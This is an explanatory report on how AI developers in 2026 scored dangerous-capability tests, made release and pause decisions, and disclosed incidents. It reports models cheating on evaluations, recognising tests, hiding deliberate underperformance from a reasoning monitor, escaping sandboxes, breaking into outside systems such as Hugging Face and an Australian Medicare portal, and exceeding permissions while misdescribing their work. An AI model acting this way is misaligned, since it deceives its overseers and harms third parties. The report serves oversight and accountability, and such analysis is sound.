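Suppose that four of the tasks the model failed in the invented example are of one type, and that the model succeeds in 20 per cent of single attempts at tasks of that type. The chance that it fails five independent attempts in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so it has about a 67 per cent chance of solving such a task at least once in five attempts. If the team runs the four tasks again with five fresh attempts at each, it can expect the model to solve about 2.7 of them on average. That raises the expected total to about 11.7 out of 20, or 58 per cent.

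Either way of counting can be appropriate, depending on the threat. An attacker who can retry unnoticed and with little effort needs only one success, so the share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant. For someone growing a virus, a failed attempt might take weeks, so the success rate for single attempts is a better guide. The security firm Irregular gave OpenAI both figures for ten long cyber scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent.

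Benchmarks differ in what they count as success. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 steps towards a working attack. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, gives credit only if the model completes the attack by the intended route. OpenAI slightly changed how it scores ExploitBench between the cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra, and disclosed that the change raised scores a little.

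Refusals can have a larger effect on the score. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, but it refused many questions or answered them only in part. To be cautious, OpenAI counted all of those as successes, because someone might find a way round the refusals, and this raised the score to 90 per cent. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its calculations. That method would give a score of about 86 per cent on OpenAI's test (38 correct out of the 44 remaining questions).

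For the laboratory questions, OpenAI bases its pass marks on human experts' scores. In one test, 36 virologists had a mean score of 22.1 per cent, and the company set the mark at 31 per cent, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. For another set it used the 80th percentile of only 12 experts, so the mark depends largely on the third- and fourth-best scores. The comparison is also indirect, because OpenAI's threshold concerns how much the model helps novices, while the pass mark shows how the model compares with experts.

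The pass marks for the most dangerous biological abilities rest on even less evidence. OpenAI writes that they are difficult to set. For three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus an empirical baseline for one of the tests, and it calls the marks preliminary. Astra missed all of them, mostly by a wide margin, so a modest change in the marks would not have affected the finding.

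The table sets out the invented example. Each row changes only one thing from the first.

| What the team decides | Result | Side of the 50 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each of 20 tasks | 9 of 20 (45%) | Under |
| To remove two failed tasks as broken | 9 of 18 (50%) | On it |
| To allow five attempts at four of the failed tasks | about 11.7 of 20 (58%) | Over |
| To count three refusals as successes | 12 of 20 (60%) | Over |
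| To count two successes as failures because the model cheated | 7 of 20 (35%) | Under |

The team could defend every row in a system card, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the others were possible. Fixing the rules before seeing the results protects against this, but somebody still has to judge what mixed results mean. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said that further laboratory trials might change that conclusion. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's finding on automated research rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. Employees who work with a model every day may well know its limits better than any benchmark can show, but this group was small and had a stake in the answer.

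### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) encountered the same problem when it tested a real model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

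| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The middle estimate is very uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the set's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The choice of rule also changes how Sol ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

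Counting cheating as failure is clearly right for a customer who wants software that works, but it is less clearly right for a safety threshold, because breaking out of a test's rules is itself a hacking skill. Still, a model that steals the answer to a long task has not shown that it could do the work, so the highest figure isn't a good measure of danger either.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR, an outside tester, therefore relied partly on the developer's own tests for its most important judgement. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, which gives whoever writes the prompt another way to influence the result.

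### OpenAI's Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and published it without any scores. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has crossed the threshold, but it was enough for OpenAI to pause some of its work.

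On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold, and gave some of its evidence. Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that were both hardened, meaning they had extra protection against attack, and had turned those flaws into working attacks. On the private set of 20 recent flaws, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two unreported flaws.

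One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's threshold is to develop such attacks, without human help, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, whose results OpenAI published two days later, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI withheld the names and settings of its own targets for good security reasons, so outsiders can't easily work out why its results were more alarming than Irregular's.

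OpenAI read the threshold strictly, though it could have tried to avoid the finding by arguing that two systems aren't "many". It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the new safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Calling a model Critical also advertises its strength, which may have offset some of the harm to OpenAI. Even so, this is good evidence that a developer can reach a finding about its own product even when that finding hurts its business.

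### Anthropic's findings on weapons and automated research

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. The CB-1 finding placed little new burden on Anthropic, because it had already promised to keep its protections against known weapons. The CB-2 finding was more convenient for the company and is harder to test.

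ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern whether a model could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a moderately resourced team without replacing its best scientist might have crossed the old threshold and would probably not cross the new one. Multiple-choice questions could not settle whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so the finding depends heavily on expert judgement.

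In 2026, Anthropic drew conclusions about two other models by comparing them with models it had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions).

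This kind of argument saves a lot of repeated work, and it is sound if the company tested the earlier model well. But any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one, and a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in one dangerous skill. The earlier assessment can also go out of date. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, and by 1 September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

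Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the speed of progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make these ratings. If the models tend to overlook certain kinds of human contribution, the whole measure will be biased, and more ratings from the same models won't correct it. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the models' answers.

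A share of 26 per cent does not by itself mean that research has doubled in speed. If all research tasks took equally long and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the real effect could be larger. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. That finding suits the company, since a doubling would cross the threshold.

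Only one of these findings, OpenAI's on Astra, clearly went against the developer's commercial interest. It was also the easiest to prove, because a working attack on a hardened browser demonstrates an ability no matter who ran the test or why. To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer has to persuade others that it tried hard enough to find it, so outsiders have to take more on trust when a finding suits the developer.

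### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If the model recognises that it is being tested, it might behave better than usual or hide an ability. A model might also mistake a real system for a simulation and act recklessly as a result.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results in its system card. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it observed are weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often showed this awareness and the testing period was short.

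Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of situations it takes to be real, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of all tests, which is half the real rate but still useful. If it recognises 98 per cent, they will see misbehaviour in 0.04 per cent, a fiftieth of the real rate. Apollo's figure counts only the cases where a model puts its recognition into words, so the true share of tests recognised may be higher.

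OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding tool. Astra's actions received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so expressed awareness probably does not explain the improvement. The comparison cannot rule out an effect from recognition that does not appear in the written reasoning.

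The same problem affects tests of ability. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. It then told them to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative, because OpenAI had told it to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

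In June, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released a little over two months later, misbehaves less, recognises tests more often and has more control over what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI attributes the drop in misbehaviour to better training, and that may be right. Test results alone cannot show whether Astra behaves better or has learned to avoid detection, and an independent tester would face the same difficulty.

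### The case for developer-run testing

The developer can examine a model in ways that outsiders usually cannot. Its staff can test unfinished versions during training, remove the model's refusals and read its unedited reasoning. Apollo, an outside evaluator, could not compare Astra's awareness of being tested with Sol's because it did not have access to Sol's reasoning. Staff can also build tests from private material that universities do not have. To measure progress towards automated research, OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 per cent of them, and OpenAI still counted this result as below its High level.

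Developers also employ people who know where a test is likely to go wrong. OpenAI's staff found that the public grading program for one cyber benchmark did not trace attacks to their causes accurately enough. They improved the grading and reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer.

Developers that test their own models can also act quickly. In August, OpenAI went from its first worrying results to a public announcement within days. If it had first needed to negotiate a contract and send Astra to an outside laboratory, its engineers might have kept using the model under weaker controls in the meantime. Apollo had three days for its entire assessment.

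Security is perhaps the most intuitive argument for keeping tests inside the company. A helpful-only model and the attacks it produces are dangerous in the wrong hands, and every outside laboratory that holds them is another place they could leak from. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside auditing, accept that many details relevant to safety should remain confidential. But testing inside the company also carries security risks. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations, when agents working on ExploitGym left their assigned tasks.

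These are strong reasons for developers to do a lot of testing, especially early on. But they don't explain why the developer should also choose the pass mark, retire the tests or decide alone what a mixed result means. Those tasks depend more on information than on control of the model, and a developer could share much of that information under confidentiality terms. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public usually cannot learn the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable results. A developer could address part of this objection by filing its tasks, number of attempts, scoring rule and pass marks with an outside body before testing begins, which would not require giving anyone access to the model.

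## How developers decide to use and release a model

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether to keep training it, use it internally or sell it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes this decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes it together with one senior employee. Other people advise the decision-makers, learn of the decision afterwards or have some power to reverse it.

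### OpenAI's procedure

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff put the results of their automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who now does most of this work, since OpenAI disputes Constantin's secondhand report that it disbanded its preparedness team. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for further tests or proposes changes to the safeguards or the terms of release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

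The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. That person can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's chair and members, who serve renewable one-year terms. An adviser who objected too often could therefore lose the seat within a year, although there is no public evidence that this has happened. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group. OpenAI could reply that one person should be answerable for the decision, and that a committee with no responsibility for the business might be too cautious.

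OpenAI's executives once had less discretion over releases. Before April 2025, the company's stated rule was not to release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. Staff still had to judge whether a model exceeded that level. The current framework has no such limit but requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the executives make the final decision on whether they do.

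The Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI announced the committee's formation in May 2024. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee oversees major model releases. An earlier account of OpenAI's safety practices had also promised that the committee would approve success criteria for model launches. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

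OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties adds a second board, at its Irish subsidiary, to oversee risk for the purposes of EU law. But OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes deployment decisions, so the chief executive's role is the same under both frameworks.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic bases its decisions on a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report.

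The officer has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group because the officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer.

The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only when it relies heavily on a comparison with the risk from other companies' models. GovAI treats this as an additional commitment for special cases. The officer interprets the policy, and so presumably has a large say in whether a report needs that approval.

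Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company and would in time elect most of the board. Those directors could dismiss a chief executive who ignored them, but that would be a slow and drastic way to stop a single release.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Recommends, but cannot block |
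| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from among its directors | Reviews decisions and demands reports; the full board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated in the policy | Approves, alongside the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board | The trust and the shareholders | Must approve the risk report in the special case; otherwise hears afterwards |
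| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | The same as the board |

None of these bodies is publicly known to have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted. This could be because they have little influence or because executives drop plans when they expect an objection, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Much less is public about how Google DeepMind makes these decisions, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company define clearly who has the authority to make them. Outsiders cannot tell whose agreement would be needed to stop a release, though the company may well have a careful procedure.

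Governments can sometimes overrule all of these people. According to the institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security.

### Internal use before release

Employees may spend weeks using a model to write code, run experiments and test other models before executives consider releasing it. The internal version often has fewer restrictions than the public product and more access to sensitive systems. In its policy, Anthropic identifies AI systems used heavily at AI companies as the most likely near-term source of sabotage. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

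OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to a model it calls Internal Model 1, one of several it began training in May and June 2026 for research only. A review at the point of release could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model.

Internal use can also make a later release safer. In July, OpenAI reported that a new model built for long tasks often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and looked for ways to act outside it. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI's staff saw this behavior before customers had the model, but the company's own systems were exposed in the meantime.

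OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers an agent used only by employees if the agent represents a substantial increase in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use rather than after. By November OpenAI had introduced a safety review for that stage.

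Anthropic explains many of its decisions about internal use after making them. Once it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next risk report must also discuss how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, so if employees started using a model on 1 March and the company made its determination on 1 April, the public might not see the analysis until 1 May.

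Withdrawing a model from internal use also slows the developer's own research, which delaying a release does not. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, so withdrawing it would slow that work, including some safety research.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, scoring its attempts at tasks.) OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, though smaller-scale training and evaluations continued (Fortune, 2026).

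OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not identify the person or committee that decided on the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at a press briefing that day. The Preparedness Framework gave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, and did not require anyone outside the company to confirm that it was safe to continue. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

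OpenAI gave on-call staff a limited power to stop work. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This seems to be the company's firmest stopping rule, because staff must act even when they are unsure. But it applies to a particular activity in progress, not to a release.

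The September pause began with such an alert. During training, a model exploited an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models.

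That pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The restart became public only on 23 October, 22 days later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Before it restarted, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the faults, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. According to the statement in The Tribune, the company found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitoring.

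This is a fairly low standard, since it allows for a difficult route that the monitors would miss or an easy one that they would catch. A higher standard may not be realistic for a large computing system, but OpenAI itself chose this one, ran the test and judged the result. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by the time OpenAI announced the restart.

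In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks that summer. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Anthropic's policy leaves decisions about development to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they could order such a pause and, outside the special case, end it without anyone else's approval.

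### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports her saying that a model that gives up at the first obstacle stays within bounds but is lazy, while a persistent one gets more done but is more likely to exceed its permissions. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than its predecessors.

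OpenAI gave up a new product when it decided not to release its next Astra model, a larger concession than postponing a training run. Its tests were internal, so outsiders know the conclusion but not how far the model fell short. The company could also reverse the decision under its own rules, without an outsider's consent. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, noted that OpenAI did not say whether the model would remain in internal testing. If employees keep using it, the decision protects the public from the risks of using the model directly but does little about the kind of risk that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

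### The incentive to go ahead

Critics of this arrangement argue that the company that judges the risk also pays for any delay, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. Suppose a developer could spend another month on safeguards, at a cost of $500 million in lost sales. The extra work would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. On average, the delay would prevent $1 billion of damage (0.005 × $200 billion), so it would be worth the cost. But if the company expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, the delay would save it $100 million on average, and it would lose money by waiting. The delay would cover its cost to the company only if the company expected to bear at least half the damage.

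The developer's lost sales are also too high an estimate of how much a delay harms everyone else. If most customers bought a similar model from a competitor that month, the developer would lose the revenue but the customers would lose little. The risk of losing sales to a competitor further strengthens a company's incentive to release. But if the competitor's safeguards were worse, the delay could move customers to a more dangerous product. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

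Defenders of self-governance mostly reply, in effect, that the company would bear more than a tenth of the damage. CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI official in the Trump administration, thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves.

Incidents cost developers money. OpenAI said that its new security requirements after the break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Straits Times reports that the company has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems may also lose customers, especially businesses that would give those models access to their own systems. Commercial pressure to fix a safety problem is strongest when the problem is also a defect in the product. GPT-6.1 is an example, because few customers want a model that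 exceeds its permissions and misdescribes its work. The pressure may be weaker if a model helps a few users to make a weapon, because it might still satisfy all the others.

Courts can also order companies to pay damages. The Future of Life Institute notes that lawsuits over deaths have multiplied, with families alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves. Those cases have identifiable victims and a record of the conversations. It would be much harder to prove that a particular model contributed to a pandemic, and no company can pay more than it owns. Liability is therefore weakest for the very large harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

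Employees can apply pressure from inside. Anthropic shows the unredacted risk report to at least 200 of them and accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of its policy. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Researchers can also resign and speak publicly, as Jacob Coxon, formerly of both companies, did in September. However, this pressure depends on what employees know, and those who own shares also lose money when a release is delayed.

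OpenAI made serious sacrifices for the sake of safety at least three times in two months of 2026, which disproves the crudest version of the incentive argument, that a developer will never do so. It's harder to say whether developers stop as often as they should. OpenAI's pauses followed a break-in, an escape onto the internet or early evidence of a dangerous capability, and the first two threatened the company as well as the public. The pauses were also short. When the September pause ended, OpenAI said it had resumed training and internal use, which suggests it had kept selling its released models throughout.

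Astra itself was a harder test of OpenAI's restraint, because it was a flagship product whose dangers fell mostly on people outside the company. OpenAI began releasing it, with stronger safeguards, two days after placing it at the Critical level. That decision may have been right, but OpenAI had written the threshold and designed the safeguards, and its executives had the final say on whether those safeguards were good enough.

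The public hears about pauses because companies announce them, but it rarely learns when executives went ahead after an adviser recommended waiting. A fair test would compare the advice with the decision for every model, including those used only internally. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so an outside reviewer with access to those records could make much of that comparison.

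## What developers disclose, and how failures come to light

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from documents its developer wrote. A system card covers one model and is normally published when that model is released. A risk report covers a company's models together and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers did not design either document for reporting accidents, and in 2026 the public learned of serious accidents from a victim, a prime minister, a newspaper and, in some cases, the developers themselves.

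### What system cards and risk reports contain

The card for a leading model typically gives test results for each risk domain in the company's framework, the company's judgement on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and results on deception and other misbehaviour. The employees who write the card also choose how to present outside testers' findings, and the card may be the only place the public sees those findings. Customers can read the card only after executives have decided to release the model.

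Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a regular schedule, whether or not it has a new product, so they can also cover models that only employees use. The public version may have redactions, but any of the employees who see the full text could spot a false statement. This is a useful check, though it works only if someone objects and the company listens.

A card lets readers see, for example, that OpenAI based its Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra on the claim that the model can break into well-protected software without human help.

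- OpenAI showed Astra's score on a public set of known flaws, with a warning about its training data, and the conditions and duration of the browser test.
- It summarised Irregular's tests, including Astra's failures on the hardest challenges.
- It withheld the names and settings of its own targets, and so the attacks as well.

Readers can check whether the card's figures are consistent and compare them with earlier cards. They can't repeat the browser test without knowing which browser it was. They also can't easily rerun the public tests at full strength, because OpenAI limits access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. These gaps would matter more if the claim were reassuring.

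A card can also be out of date on the day it appears. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, it had already found that other Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic told the public six days later. Opus 5 was not one of the models involved, and Anthropic needed some time to warn the organisations, but customers who relied on the card that first week lacked relevant facts about how closely related models had behaved.

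There is a larger gap in disclosure about models that a developer never releases. A document tied to a product launch would not have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face or the internal agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal. Anthropic's 30-day rule for analysing riskier internal models fills only part of this gap.

### Four incidents in 2026

| What happened | When | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected learned | When the public learned |
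|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own detection; on 20 July OpenAI told it who was responsible | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
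| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in at least two of the three cases | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Gemini entered the systems of three companies | May | Apparently Irregular, which ran the test | End of July | No date made public | 18 September, after press questions |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible, and also reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how its staff then discovered that its own agents were responsible. An internal alert on 19 July led them to files the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20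 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. The alert would probably have led OpenAI to Hugging Face even without the disclosure, but because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, the two companies could no longer have settled the matter privately.

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its own review on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found all three incidents. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were affected, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Two of the three organisations involved had not noticed anything, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission and encourages other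 developers to carry out similar reviews.

Anthropic deserves credit for telling the organisations within three days and everyone else within six. But that speed also means the breaches were fairly easy to find once somebody looked. Evidence of the earliest one had been in test records since April, so Anthropic could have found it months sooner.

Google's case may have come to light through the same chain of events. Anthropic told its testing partner about the breaches on 27 July. Irregular, which was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, alerted all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If these events are connected, most of what the public knows about these incidents goes back to one company that noticed an intruder and promptly disclosed it.

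### Who should hear first

On 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into Australia's Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes as billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

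For almost eight weeks, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. For another four weeks it knew, or at least had a record, and did not tell the agency. The Australian government accounted for most of the last two weeks of the delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about a day and a half after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

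Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That seems right, because a two-line warning in August would have let the agency close the portal about a month earlier. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short".

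There are better reasons to delay telling the public, since an announcement before the repair could have led criminals to the same weakness. The Australian government also wanted time. Documents quoted by Information Age show that ministerial staff worried OpenAI might go public first, and that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The victim of a breach therefore doesn't always favor disclosure, which can embarrass a government agency as well as the developer.

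On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, with six cases that did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* attributes this omission to the framework's "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties, in which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The portal had been offline for a day by then, so there was less reason to withhold the case, although OpenAI's review had also identified activity on other Australian government sites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach eight days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency had rated the incident's impact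 as low.

Google, by contrast, said that Gemini's break-ins at three companies did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It had known about them for about seven weeks when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay people who find flaws in their software. It also said that Gemini had acted appropriately because it ended each intrusion after identifying the systems as real. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google had notified the authorities.

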